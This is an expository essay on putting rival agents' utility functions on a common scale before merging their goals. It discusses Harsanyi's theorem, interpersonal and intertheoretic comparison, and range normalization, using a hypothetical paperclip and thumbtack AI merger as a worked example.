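# Putting rival agents' utilities on a common scale before merging their goals

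## Why a weighted sum needs a common scale

A merger of goals is a proposed agreement between two agents that want different things. Instead of fighting or trading indefinitely, they build one successor, give it everything they own, and have it maximize a weighted sum of their utility functions. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. The size of the numbers is partly a convention, because doubling all of them gives a function that still describes the same agent. The weights therefore have no definite meaning until someone decides how many units of one agent's utility count as equal to one unit of the other's.

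Some writers think nothing could settle how one agent's utility compares with another's. Others would rescale each utility function so that all have the same range or variance, let the agents bargain over the outcome directly, or look for a standard outside the agents' preferences. Economists have argued about the same question for human welfare since at least the 1930s, and philosophers face it when someone is unsure which moral theory is true.

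### The proposed merger

An early statement of the idea appears in Dai's (2008) mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, which begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the permanent expense of making employees serve the firm's interests instead of their own. Dai argued that two AI systems could merge without agency costs. They would build a third AI to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, check during construction that it would do so, and transfer their assets to it.

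Ten years later, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the merger with an example in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. War would waste resources on weapons, might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and might provoke the loser into scorched-earth tactics. It would also be unnecessary if both could predict the result. So if both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, they might rewrite themselves as a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Alexander preferred this to a treaty that gives each side half the universe, partly because some resources are better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks. A single owner can put each resource to its best use.

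The effect of a 60-40 mix depends on the scale each AI uses for its utilities. Suppose that the successor scores 0.6 for every paperclip and 0.4 for every thumbtack. If every lump of metal can become either one paperclip or one thumbtack, the successor makes only paperclips. It would make thumbtacks only from metal that could yield more than 1.5 thumbtacks per paperclip. (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a version of this problem, in which the weighted sum serves only the likelier winner and the other AI would refuse to merge.) Now suppose that the thumbtack AI had always scored ten points per thumbtack instead of one. It would have made all the same choices before the merger, but a lump of metal would now be worth 0.6 to the successor as a paperclip and 4 as a thumbtack. The successor would make only thumbtacks, even though the agreed odds of victory were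 the same.

### What gambles fix and what they leave free

A thumbtack can be scored at one point or ten because of how a utility function gets its numbers. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the procedure with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas best, strawberries less, and coconuts least. To place strawberries on the scale, we offer this person a choice between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *p* and a coconut otherwise. We adjust *p* until the person does not care which they get. If that happens when *p* is one half, strawberries lie midway between bananas and coconuts. If it happens when *p* is close to zero, strawberries lie close to coconuts.

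If the banana has utility 1 and the coconut has utility 0, the strawberry's utility is *p*. This method works for any agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms require that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences are not circular, that mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses their order, and that any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset by making its probability small enough.

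But nothing forced the choice of 1 and 0. Score the banana 30 and the coconut 10, and a strawberry at the midpoint gets 20. In general, the new number for any fruit is

new utility = (new banana − new coconut) × old utility + new coconut.

This is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies the function by a positive number and then adds a constant. The old and new functions rank every gamble the same way, and any two functions that represent the same agent in this way are related by such a transformation. All the versions have the same ratios between differences. The step from coconut to strawberry is as large as the step from strawberry to banana whether the numbers run from 0 to 1 or from 10 to 30. No version can be used to compare the size of that step with a step in somebody else's preferences, because the procedure used only this agent's preferences.

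The two parts of the transformation behave very differently once two functions go into a sum. Write the merged score of an option as

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the two agents' utilities for the option and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Replace the second agent's function by the equivalent au₂ + b. The score becomes

W′ = w₁u₁ + (a·w₂)u₂ + w₂b.

The last term is the same for every option, so it shifts all the scores equally and cannot change which one is highest. But the multiplier *a* has the same effect as changing the weight from w₂ to a·w₂. The economist John Harsanyi made the same distinction for welfare in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). He observed that a sum of utilities requires everyone's numbers to be in the same units, but not to have comparable zero points.

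### Harsanyi's theorem

The main reason to use a weighted sum, despite this trouble, is a theorem about social welfare that Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem assumes that every individual ranks gambles according to expected utility theory, and that the overall ranking, society's or the merged agent's, also follows that theory. It also assumes a Pareto condition: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Under these assumptions, the overall ranking is given by some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights.

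Both conditions would appeal to agents considering a merger. They would hardly build a successor that passes over an option they both prefer. It would also be strange for two expected-utility maximizers to want a successor that violates expected utility theory, though Dai's thumbtack-like cases give a reason to want one. Writers on AI alignment use the theorem for a similar purpose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts how they require an AI system serving many people to satisfy the axioms, and conclude that its utility function must be a weighted aggregate of those people's utility functions.

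Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short proof that shows where the weights come from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. An apple has utility *a* on Ann's own scale, and a strawberry has utility *s* on Bob's. On a third, overall scale, bananas for both score 1 and coconuts for both score 0. The problem is to find *x*, the overall score of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

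1. Compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, the coin decides which one of them gets their fruit, and the other gets a coconut. Each person, looking only at their own prospects, faces the same even chance either way. By the Pareto condition the two flips are equally good overall.
2. The first flip is worth half of *x*. The second is worth half the score of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the score of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".
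3. Take "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob". For Ann, an apple is as good as a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise, and Bob gets a coconut regardless. So this outcome scores *a* times *w*, where *w* is the overall score of "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob". By the same reasoning the other outcome scores *s* times *v*, where *v* is the overall score of "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob".
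4. Put these together and x = a·w + s·v.

The overall score is therefore a weighted sum with weights *w* and *v*. The weight *w* measures how good it is overall for Ann to have her favourite while Bob has his least favourite, which is the sort of conflict that a rule for merging goals is supposed to resolve. The proof derives the weights from an overall ranking that is already given, so someone who does not yet have a ranking learns that the score must be a weighted sum but not which weights to use.

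Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, applies Harsanyi's theorem to agents seeking a compromise and remarks that it leaves the choice of weights open. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from the same theorem and add axioms to determine the weights. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out, and it fails when they disagree.

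### Eight options and one exchange rate

The proposed remedies can be compared using a small example in which a paperclip agent and a thumbtack agent must choose among eight options, A to H. Following Alexander's odds, they have agreed on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The table shows each agent's original utilities, the merged score, and the merged score after multiplying all the thumbtack agent's utilities by ten.

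| Option | Paperclip agent | Thumbtack agent | Merged score | Merged score, thumbtack utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, C, D | 50 | 10 | 34 | 70 |
| E, F, G | 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| H | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40 |

On the original numbers the merged agent picks A, with 60 points against 34 for B. After the multiplication it picks B, with 70 against 60. C and D tie with B in both cases. These duplicates don't affect the result here, but they do affect rules that average over the options. The thumbtack agent's preferences are the same in both cases. It cares only whether it gets one of B, C, D and H or one of the other four. No gamble among these options could reveal whether the gap between the two groups is "really" 10 or 100, because the agent judges every gamble only by the probability of getting an option from the better group.

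What the multiplication changed is the exchange rate between the two functions. Call it *r*: the number of paperclip units that count as equal to one thumbtack unit, before the weights apply. The merged score of an option is then

0.6 × (paperclip utility) + 0.4 × r × (thumbtack utility).

Option A scores 60 whatever *r* is. Option B scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × *r* × 10, or 30 + 4*r*, so it beats A exactly when *r* is greater than 7.5. The first merged score in the table implicitly used a rate of 1, and the second used a rate of 10.

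E, F and G always score 30 points less than A, and H always scores 30 points less than B, so none of them can win. These are the options that the Pareto condition rules out, since for each of them some alternative is better for one agent and no worse for the other. That leaves A and B. The agents disagree about which is better, and the choice depends entirely on *r*.

Any rule for normalizing utility functions amounts to a choice of this number. If a rule divides the paperclip agent's utilities by s₁ and the thumbtack agent's by s₂, one normalized unit is worth s₁ of the original paperclip units and s₂ of the original thumbtack units, so the rule sets *r* to s₁/s₂. It picks B if that ratio is above 7.5 and A if it is below. Bargaining solutions instead select an outcome first, and one can then work out which weights and rates would have led to it.

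The weights affect the choice only in combination with the rate r. With weights w₁ for the paperclip agent and w₂ for the thumbtack agent, B beats A when r × w₂/w₁ is greater than 5. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with a rate of 9 therefore produce a merged agent that always makes the same choices as one with equal weights and a rate of 6. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this fact to eliminate weights. Because each person's unit is arbitrary, one can choose units that already include the weights and then take a plain sum.

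The rate matters to anyone negotiating a merger. A thumbtack agent could accept a weight of only 0.1 against 0.9 and still come out ahead by securing a rate of 60, because A would then score 90 and B 105. Alexander's suggestion that the shares should match the chances of victory assumes there is some rate at which equal shares would mean equal treatment. Until the parties have found that rate, they can't tell from a 60-40 split how much the stronger side has gained from being stronger.

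Agents still face this question if they stay separate and each give some consideration to the other's goal. Treutlein studied agents in distant parts of a universe who never meet but may still benefit from a compromise. Under fairly general conditions, the outcome is Pareto optimal only if they all maximize the same weighted sum. Suppose one agent would have to give up 5 paperclip units to make another thumbtack unit, and a second would have to give up 10. If the first makes one more thumbtack unit and the second makes one fewer, the thumbtack total stays the same and there are 5 more paperclip units. This waste disappears only when both agents trade the two goods off at the same rate, and Treutlein's result does not determine that rate.

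### The same gap for persons and for moral theories

Harsanyi was interested in people, for whom the missing exchange rate is the old problem of interpersonal comparison. His dictionary article starts with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. The ticket should presumably go to the friend who would enjoy it most, but deciding who that is requires comparing one person's gain with another's. Utility functions derived from each friend's own preferences between gambles cannot supply that comparison. The philosopher Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that a sum of utilities from entirely separate rankings is "not even well-defined".

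Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a three-way dispute about how Harsanyi's theorem relates to interpersonal comparisons. John Broome held that the theorem assumes them, Richard Jeffrey that they can be derived from it, and Jacob Nebel, more recently, that neither is true. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, and the proof above seems to support them. It converts Ann's good and Bob's good into points on the overall scale, at rates that the overall ranking has to supply. It never compares the two directly, which would be like comparing a length with a mass.

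Further information about people could close the gap. Suppose it makes sense to say that Ann in one situation is exactly as well off as Bob in another. Harsanyi showed that two such matches, at different levels, are enough. If Ann's lower and higher levels equal Bob's, then her gain in moving from the lower to the higher equals his, which fixes the rate for converting between all their other gains. Many people find such matches natural for hunger or pain, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a paperclip maximizer to be exactly as well off as a thumbtack maximizer.

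Moral uncertainty has the same structure. A person who is unsure which of two moral theories is true may want to weight each option's choice-worthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory, by the probability that the theory is correct. Suppose the first theory has probability 0.6, and A scores 100 and B scores 50 under it. The second has probability 0.4, and A scores 0 and B scores 10 under it. The arithmetic is the same as for the paperclip and thumbtack agents, so the threshold is again 7.5. We can't tell from the second theory's verdicts about gambles whether its ten points represent a small courtesy or a grave duty, and the first theory doesn't settle the question either. Here, though, 0.6 and 0.4 are degrees of belief rather than bargaining strength, which is one reason to doubt that a rule suited to one of these problems must suit the others.

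## The view that no common scale exists

Sceptics hold that nothing can fix an exchange rate between different agents' utilities. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, describes a version of this as the orthodox view in economics, which holds that comparing people's utilities is impossible because observation cannot settle the comparison. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued from introspection that A cannot measure what goes on in B's mind, nor B what goes on in A's, and that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". W. S. Jevons had earlier imagined a mind that felt every pleasure and pain a thousand times as strongly as another. Its owner would still make the same choices, and nobody could discover the difference.

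Better instruments might not make people's utilities comparable. List supposes that we could observe people's facial expressions, heartbeats and neural activity as well as their choices, and measure them all on one scale. If Ann and Bob each receive a gift and both readings rise by 50, they have gained equally only if a unit of utility raises the reading by the same amount in each of them. A sceptic can multiply all Ann's utilities by ten, suppose that each unit raises her reading by a tenth as much, and fit every observation just as well. Harsanyi thought it bad scientific method to postulate a hidden difference between people who behave alike, but the sceptic replies that there is no scientific reason to postulate equality either.

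Two thermometers with different units can be compared by putting them in the same pan of water, but Luce and Raiffa remarked in 1957 that for utility we seem to have no "outside thing" which both persons can measure. Osborne (1978) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons* that assigning matching numbers doesn't create comparability either. We could score Smith 0 and Jones 1 for both temperature and intelligence without learning how a degree compares with a point of intelligence.

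### Moral theories without a common unit

Hudson in 1989 and Gracely in 1996 raised the same difficulty for moral theories. John Broome's example concerns two theories that look easy to compare: total utilitarianism, which measures an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which divides that sum by the number of people. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, uses Broome's example to show that the obvious exchange rate between the two theories is bad.

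If a policy gives each of eight billion people one more unit of well-being, the total rises by eight billion and the average by one. If one unit of average counts the same as one unit of total, someone 99% confident in average utilitarianism would still follow total utilitarianism in almost every choice where the two conflict. We could count a unit of average as eight billion units of total, which makes the theories agree about the size of any change that doesn't affect the number of people. But a century ago the same reasoning would have given a rate of about two billion. Gustafsson considers every alternative to the one-to-one rate arbitrary and even less plausible than that rate.

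He thinks the problem is that there is no reason to choose one exchange rate between the two theories over another, not that they lack a master scale. Dollars and yen, for example, have an exchange rate without a master currency.

### What the sceptic denies

"There is no common scale" can mean at least three things. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, wrote that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", which implies that there is no right answer to whether *r* is 7 or 8. Jevons's remark suggests instead that there is a right answer but we can never learn it. List distinguishes these views, noting that evidence may fail to determine a comparison whether or not a further fact would make it true. The distinction matters because an agent can try to estimate a hidden quantity but not one that doesn't exist.

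For the paperclip and thumbtack agents, the first claim seems stronger. Jevons was writing about a person's feelings, which nobody else can inspect, whereas two AI systems could show each other their code. The paperclip agent might find the number 10 stored beside "thumbtack", but the choice of 10 over 1 would still be arbitrary. Even complete access to the other machine would not reveal an exchange rate between their utilities, unless those utilities also measured something like feelings.

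The third claim is that comparisons are possible but need a value judgment from outside the preferences. This was closer to Robbins's own position. Pivato (2010) notes in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Robbins called such comparisons purely normative but allowed normative analysis an important role in economics. In the preface to the second edition of his essay, Robbins (1932) defended computing aggregates such as national income, provided the economist knows the assumptions are conventional. He later wrote that his differences with Roy Harrod had "very slender" practical implications, in a comment that appears in a 1997 collection as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

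List shows that it is enough to stipulate that moving from deprivation to plenty is an equal gain for everyone, whereas Harsanyi used two matches between people's levels of well-being. In the running example, we might stipulate that moving from E to A is as large a gain for the paperclip agent as moving from E to B is for the thumbtack agent. The first gain is 50 units on the paperclip agent's scale and the second is 10 on the thumbtack agent's, so *r* is 5 and A wins. Other stipulations give other rates, though Daniel Hausman argued that preferences alone could warrant only one stipulation, that everyone's best outcomes are equally good and everyone's worst are equally bad.

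A government can make a stipulation of this kind and defend it to voters, but no such authority stands over two agents negotiating a merger, and the paperclip agent has good reason to reject any stipulation that puts *r* above 7.5. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, describe a broad consensus that comparisons require outside normative judgments, then propose a measure meant to avoid them. In ethics, *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* holds that the difficulty is justifying any particular comparison. It argues that Jennifer Carr's proposal to spread one's confidence over narrower hypotheses instead of whole theories does not remove that difficulty.

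### Choosing without an exchange rate

Someone who denies that a common scale exists still has to make decisions, and a theorem of Arrow's limits how. Suppose we want a rule that takes any set of utility functions and ranks all the options. The rule must respect the Pareto condition, rank any two options using only the utilities of those two, and not let one person's preferences always prevail. List explains that no rule can meet all these requirements if utilities are not comparable between people in any way, even when they come from preferences over gambles. The sceptic must therefore give up at least one of them. If the units of utility are comparable, adding up the utilities meets them all.

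The most cautious course is to rank options by the Pareto condition alone and accept an incomplete ranking. In the running example, this leaves A and B unranked relative to each other, and the choice between them was all the agents disagreed about.

Agents can also divide their resources instead of merging their goals. Pivato points to the theory of fair allocation, which works with things one can count and exchange and so avoids comparing welfare. Suppose there are ten tonnes of each of two ores. A tonne of the first makes three paperclips or one thumbtack, and a tonne of the second makes one paperclip or three thumbtacks. A 60-40 split of each ore yields 24 paperclips and 16 thumbtacks, whereas a single owner could have made 30 of each.

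Trade can recover the loss. If the paperclip agent swaps its six tonnes of the second ore for the other agent's four tonnes of the first, they also end up with 30 of each. A competitive market would set those terms without anyone comparing a paperclip with a thumbtack. But the agents then have to negotiate and enforce the trade, which Dai's merger was supposed to avoid. Trade also can't help with decisions where there is nothing to divide, since the agents can't each take a share of option A.

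Drawing lots for who decides does work for such choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call the result the random dictator point. With probability 0.6 the paperclip agent wins the draw and picks A. Otherwise the thumbtack agent wins. It is indifferent between B, C, D and H, so assume the agents have agreed that the winner breaks ties in the loser's favour, which leads it to pick B. The expected utilities are

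paperclip agent: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80

thumbtack agent: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Without the agreement about ties, the thumbtack agent might pick H, and the paperclip agent's expectation would fall to 60 with no benefit to anyone. Multiplying the thumbtack agent's utilities by ten turns its 4 into 40 but changes neither the odds nor the picks, so the lottery is independent of scale. This also means that the odds stay at 60-40 however much either side stands to lose.

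In this example, no available option is better for both agents than the lottery between A and B. A ninth option, worth 85 to the paperclip agent and 6 to the thumbtack agent, would change that. Both would prefer it to the lottery, but neither would pick it after winning the draw, because each likes another option better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a simpler case, with three options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two parties. An even draw gives each party an expected 0.5, and the middle option gives both 0.7. The parties could agree to abandon the lottery whenever they both prefer something else, but if several options beat it, they would have to bargain over which one to take.

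For moral uncertainty, Gracely, and later Gustafsson and Torpman, defended *My Favourite Theory*, under which a person acts on whichever moral theory they find most probable and ignores the rest. This is hopeless as a rule for mergers, since the paperclip agent would get A every time and the thumbtack agent would refuse to sign, but a single person has no second party who can refuse. The usual objection is that the rule ignores stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with 51% confidence in a theory on which A is slightly better than B, and 49% in one on which A is enormously worse. Under the rule, this person chooses A. Its defenders can answer that "slightly" and "enormously" compare units across theories, which they think is impossible.

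Gustafsson has since rejected the rule, using an argument that doesn't depend on such a comparison. Suppose you consider two theories equally likely, and you know that a new argument will soon raise the probability of one of them to 60%. If it favours the first theory, you will choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe option worth 4 on both. If it favours the second theory, the risky option will instead be worth 1 on the first theory and 5 on the second. My Favourite Theory selects the risky option in both cases, because the more probable theory values it at 5 and the safe option at 4.

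If the first theory is true, the news favours it with probability 0.6, so following the rule has an expected value, by that theory's measure, of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The calculation for the second theory is identical, so the rule leads to a worse plan whichever theory is true. Drawing lots at each choice, with odds of 60-40 for the favoured theory, raises the expected value to 3.64, which is still below 4 under either theory. Gustafsson extends the objection to several other methods that avoid intertheoretic comparisons, including variance normalization.

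A fixed exchange rate avoids the objection, even if the rate is arbitrary. Suppose a person always uses the same rate and maximizes the sum of the theories' utilities, weighted by the person's current confidence in each theory. They can't end up with a plan that every theory ranks below another available plan, because the worse plan would also have a lower expected sum. The risk of ending up with such a plan seems to me the most serious problem with having no rate, though it doesn't help in choosing one.

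### Everyday comparisons and rough ones

A natural reply to the sceptic is that people compare utilities all the time. List gives the example of a cook who replaces Marmite pâté with chocolate crêpes because one guest finds Marmite revolting and the other would miss it only a little. Pivato adds that people also make such comparisons within their own lives. Someone who saves for old age, starts psychotherapy or decides to get an education is weighing the interests of a future self whose tastes and feelings may be quite different.

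Osborne answers that such talk is a figure of speech. If we give a spare ballet ticket to Jones because he "enjoys it more" than Smith, we mean only that ballet ranks high among the things Jones likes and lower among the things Smith likes. Over a series of gifts, we can try to give each man things he ranks highly without comparing the two men. This may be a fair account of presents, but a giver who awards a single ticket on that basis is treating a high place in one man's ranking as worth more than a lower place in another's, which amounts to a rough exchange rate. The account is also hard to apply to Amartya Sen's question, which Pivato repeats, of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans.

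Sen concluded that some comparisons are obvious even if precise ones are impossible. He proposed using a range of weights for people's utilities and ranking one option above another only if it scores higher for every weight in the range. This ranks more pairs of options than the Pareto condition does, but not all. In one of Pivato's models, people's utilities share a zero point but their scales differ by an unknown factor, and the limits on this factor widen with the psychological distance between the people. If the limits are a half and two at distance 1, they are an eighth and eight at distance 3. Human beings may be close enough for the limits to be useful, but a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer, with no common past and perhaps nothing like human feelings, could be so far apart that the limits exclude almost nothing.

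Comparability may also be partial because only some pairs of moral theories can be compared. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Intertheoretic value comparison* that theories with enough principles in common can often be compared precisely, even if widely different theories cannot be compared at all. For example, two theories might be comparable if both add up welfare and disagree only about whether fish have any. Tarsney concludes that incomparability between some theories is not a general argument against hedging between theories.

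Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack agents agree only that *r* lies between 4 and 6. Option B then scores between 46 and 54 and A scores 60, so A wins at any rate in that range. If they agree only that *r* lies between 5 and 10, B scores between 50 and 70, and the ranking of A and B is undetermined. A still ranks above H, which scores at most 40. The Pareto condition could not rank A and H, since each agent prefers a different one.

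How the agents should choose between A and B depends on why the range is wide. Pivato compares the possibilities to two reasons we might be unable to say which of two distant events happened first. In classical physics there is an answer, but we may lack clocks precise enough to find it. In special relativity, some pairs of events have no order in time. If *r* is like the second case, neither A nor B is better, and the agents need some other way to choose, such as a lottery.

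If *r* has a true value that the agents don't know, they might try averaging over the possibilities. If every rate from 5 to 10 is equally likely, the average is 7.5, and A and B tie at 60. But the agents could equally well use thumbtack units, dividing the paperclip agent's utilities by *r* instead of multiplying the thumbtack agent's by it. A then averages about 8.32 and B about 8.16, so A wins. Because the same beliefs about the exchange rate give different results in different units, the agents would first have to agree on whose unit to hold fixed.

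## Giving every agent the same range

Instead of choosing whose unit to keep, both agents could adopt a new one. Range normalization scores each agent's worst option 0 and its best option 1, and places everything else in proportion:

normalized utility = (utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility).

Normalization divides each agent's utilities by that agent's range. In the running example, the paperclip agent's utilities run from 0 to 100 and the thumbtack agent's from 0 to 10, so the exchange rate *r* is 100/10, or 10. The table shows the normalized utilities and the merged scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

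| Option | Paperclip agent | Thumbtack agent | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B, C, D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| E, F, G | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| H | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The merged agent picks B, by 0.70 to 0.60. If the thumbtack agent had scored everything ten times as high, its range would also have been ten times as large, and the table would be the same. B wins under any split of the weights that gives the thumbtack agent more than one third.

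### The same rule in economics and ethics

Welfare economists call this the zero-one rule, and Amartya Sen was already criticizing it in 1970. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives it from a set of axioms. The title is their name for normalizing everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and then adding them up.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a Principle of Equity among Moral Theories in 2000. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes it in full. In any situation, the principle gives every theory's best available action the same maximum degree of rightness and every theory's worst available action the same minimum. A theory that rates all the available actions the same has no range to divide by, so Lockhart treated all its actions as maximally right. This exception never changes a decision because it adds the same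 amount to every option.

Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods also routinely normalize utilities, according to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019). They often make each agent's utilities sum to one instead of equalizing the ranges, but they do so partly for the same reason, which is that it resembles giving each voter one vote.

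### Which axiom makes the range the unit

By Arrow's theorem, if utilities are not comparable, no rule for merging them can meet all of Arrow's conditions. Dhillon and Mertens weakened the condition that the ranking of any two options depend only on the utilities of those two, mainly so that the intensity of preferences could count. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of why one might want this. One agent values option A at 1 and option B at 0, another values A at 0 and B at 1, and both value option C at the same number. Arrow's condition requires the same overall ranking whether that number is 0.01 or 0.99, although C is almost the worst option for both agents in the first case and almost the best in the second.

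The weaker condition is independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if some gamble among the other options is exactly as good for every agent. Suppose we add a ninth option to the running example, worth 75 to the paperclip agent and 5 to the thumbtack agent. Both agents value it the same as an even coin flip between A and B. If they changed their minds and valued it at 90 and 2, it would be equivalent to an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. In both cases, the option gives them nothing they couldn't already get by gambling, so the axiom requires that the change not affect the ranking of the original eight.

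Anonymity requires the overall ranking to stay the same if the agents swap preferences. There is also a weak requirement that the overall ranking respond in the right direction to the agents' preferences, along with a continuity condition and a few minor conditions. For example, one minor condition requires a society to be indifferent if all its members are completely indifferent.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, simplified the axioms, which makes it easier to see what each one does.

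1. The Pareto condition gives a weighted sum of 0-to-1 utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. At this stage the weights may depend on everyone's preferences. A planner could give extra weight to a person whose preferences are unusual, to protect minorities, or very little weight to a person with bad taste.
2. A separability axiom says that the trade-off between two agents may depend only on those two agents' preferences. If there are at least three agents, it follows that each agent's weight depends only on that agent's own preferences. This rules out extra weight for minorities.
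3. The redundancy axiom removes even that dependence. Take an agent whose best option is *a* and whose worst is *c*, and suppose that everyone else is indifferent between *a*, *b* and *c*. Wherever *b* lies on this agent's scale, it is equivalent for everybody to some gamble between *a* and *c*. It is therefore redundant, and moving it can't change the agent's weight. A series of such moves can turn any preferences into any others, so the weight is the same for all of them. This rules out a penalty for bad taste.
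4. Anonymity makes the weights equal.

The third step makes the range the unit. Moving *b* between the extremes changes the average and variance of the agent's utilities but not their range, so a rule that divided by their standard deviation would violate the axiom. Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, instead attributes comparability to anonymity, because it stops us from using different scales for different people. But without anonymity, we still have a sum of 0-to-1 utilities with fixed, possibly unequal weights, as in a 60-40 merger.

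Börgers and Choo's theorem doesn't cover the running example because it requires at least three agents and more than six times as many options as agents. Börgers and Choo also report errors in the statement and proof of Dhillon's main theorem, and they don't know whether the errors can be fixed.

### Arguments from equal extremes

*Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) contains a theorem that does apply to two agents. The paper measures the strength of a preference by a change in probability. The paperclip agent regards B as equivalent to an even gamble between its best option, A, and its worst, H, so its preference for A over B has strength 0.5. The thumbtack agent's preference for B over A has strength 1. Under the impartiality axiom, if only two agents disagree about a pair of gambles, and their preferences are equally strong, the gambles are equally good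 overall.

Compared with A, a coin flip between B and E lowers the paperclip agent's utility by 0.5 and raises the thumbtack agent's by 0.5, so by impartiality it ties with A. B is better than the flip for the thumbtack agent and no worse for the paperclip agent, so by the Pareto condition B ranks above the flip, and therefore above A.

This is a neat argument for agents of equal standing, but its measure of strength already assumes that the distance from worst to best is the same for both. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this assumption is a normative judgment. Following Robbins, they treat people as if everyone had the same capacity for well-being.

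Karni had reached relative utilitarianism in 1998 by comparing levels of well-being instead of strengths of preference. As Karni and Weymark explain, he assumed that two people are equally well off if they have the same chance of getting their best outcome and otherwise get their worst. Everyone's worst outcomes therefore match, as do their best, which gives the two matches Harsanyi needed to fix an exchange rate. Karni then required an impartial observer to be indifferent when one person's gain equals another's loss on this scale. The resulting rule divides each person's utility by its range and adds up the results.

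*Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal, 2000) considers how to share out a stock of goods. Its key axiom is that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever that person is, and each person's weight is then the inverse of the most utility they could get from the stock. With ten tonnes of each of the two ores described earlier, either agent could make 40 of its own product if it owned everything. Forty paperclips therefore count the same as forty thumbtacks, and if each agent scores one point per item, *r* is 1.

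Segal's axiom fills the gap left by the proof with Ann and Bob. If giving Ann her favourite fruit and Bob his least favourite is as good overall as the reverse, their weights are equal. In the running example, A and H each give one agent its best outcome and the other its worst, so the corresponding judgment is that the two options would tie if the agents had equal weights. That requires 100 paperclip units to equal 10 thumbtack units. Two rivals could discuss this judgment more easily than axioms about how the ranking should change if their preferences were different, though the paperclip agent might object that it has more to lose.

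### Hausman's claim that nothing else is possible

Hausman argued in 1995 that preferences alone justify comparing agents' utilities only by the zero-one rule. The argument has some appeal, because every agent has a best and a worst option in a finite set, and these are natural points at which to match their scales.

But *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equalizing other statistics can also put utilities on a common scale. Sen had suggested setting each person's worst option at 0 and making that person's utilities sum to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why one should equalize the maximum and minimum rather than the mean and maximum. Like equalizing the range, these rules give the same result however an agent first wrote down its utilities. In the running example they also give the same rate of 10, because each agent's average utility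 lies halfway between those of its best and worst options, but in general the rates differ.

The reply shows that more than one comparison is possible, but the range does need less information. To compute it, we only have to know which options exist, whereas a mean or a variance also requires us to decide how much weight to give each option.

### Theories with only two verdicts

The range also doesn't depend on how the options are distributed between the extremes, which is the basis of the main objection to using it. Suppose one moral theory sorts all actions into permitted and forbidden, while another rates most actions as nearly equal and rare ones as extremely good or bad. After range normalization, the difference between a permitted and a forbidden action always counts for a full point under the first theory, while an ordinary decision may count for only a tiny fraction of a point under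 the second. The first theory will therefore dominate ordinary decisions, even if we think both are equally likely to be true.

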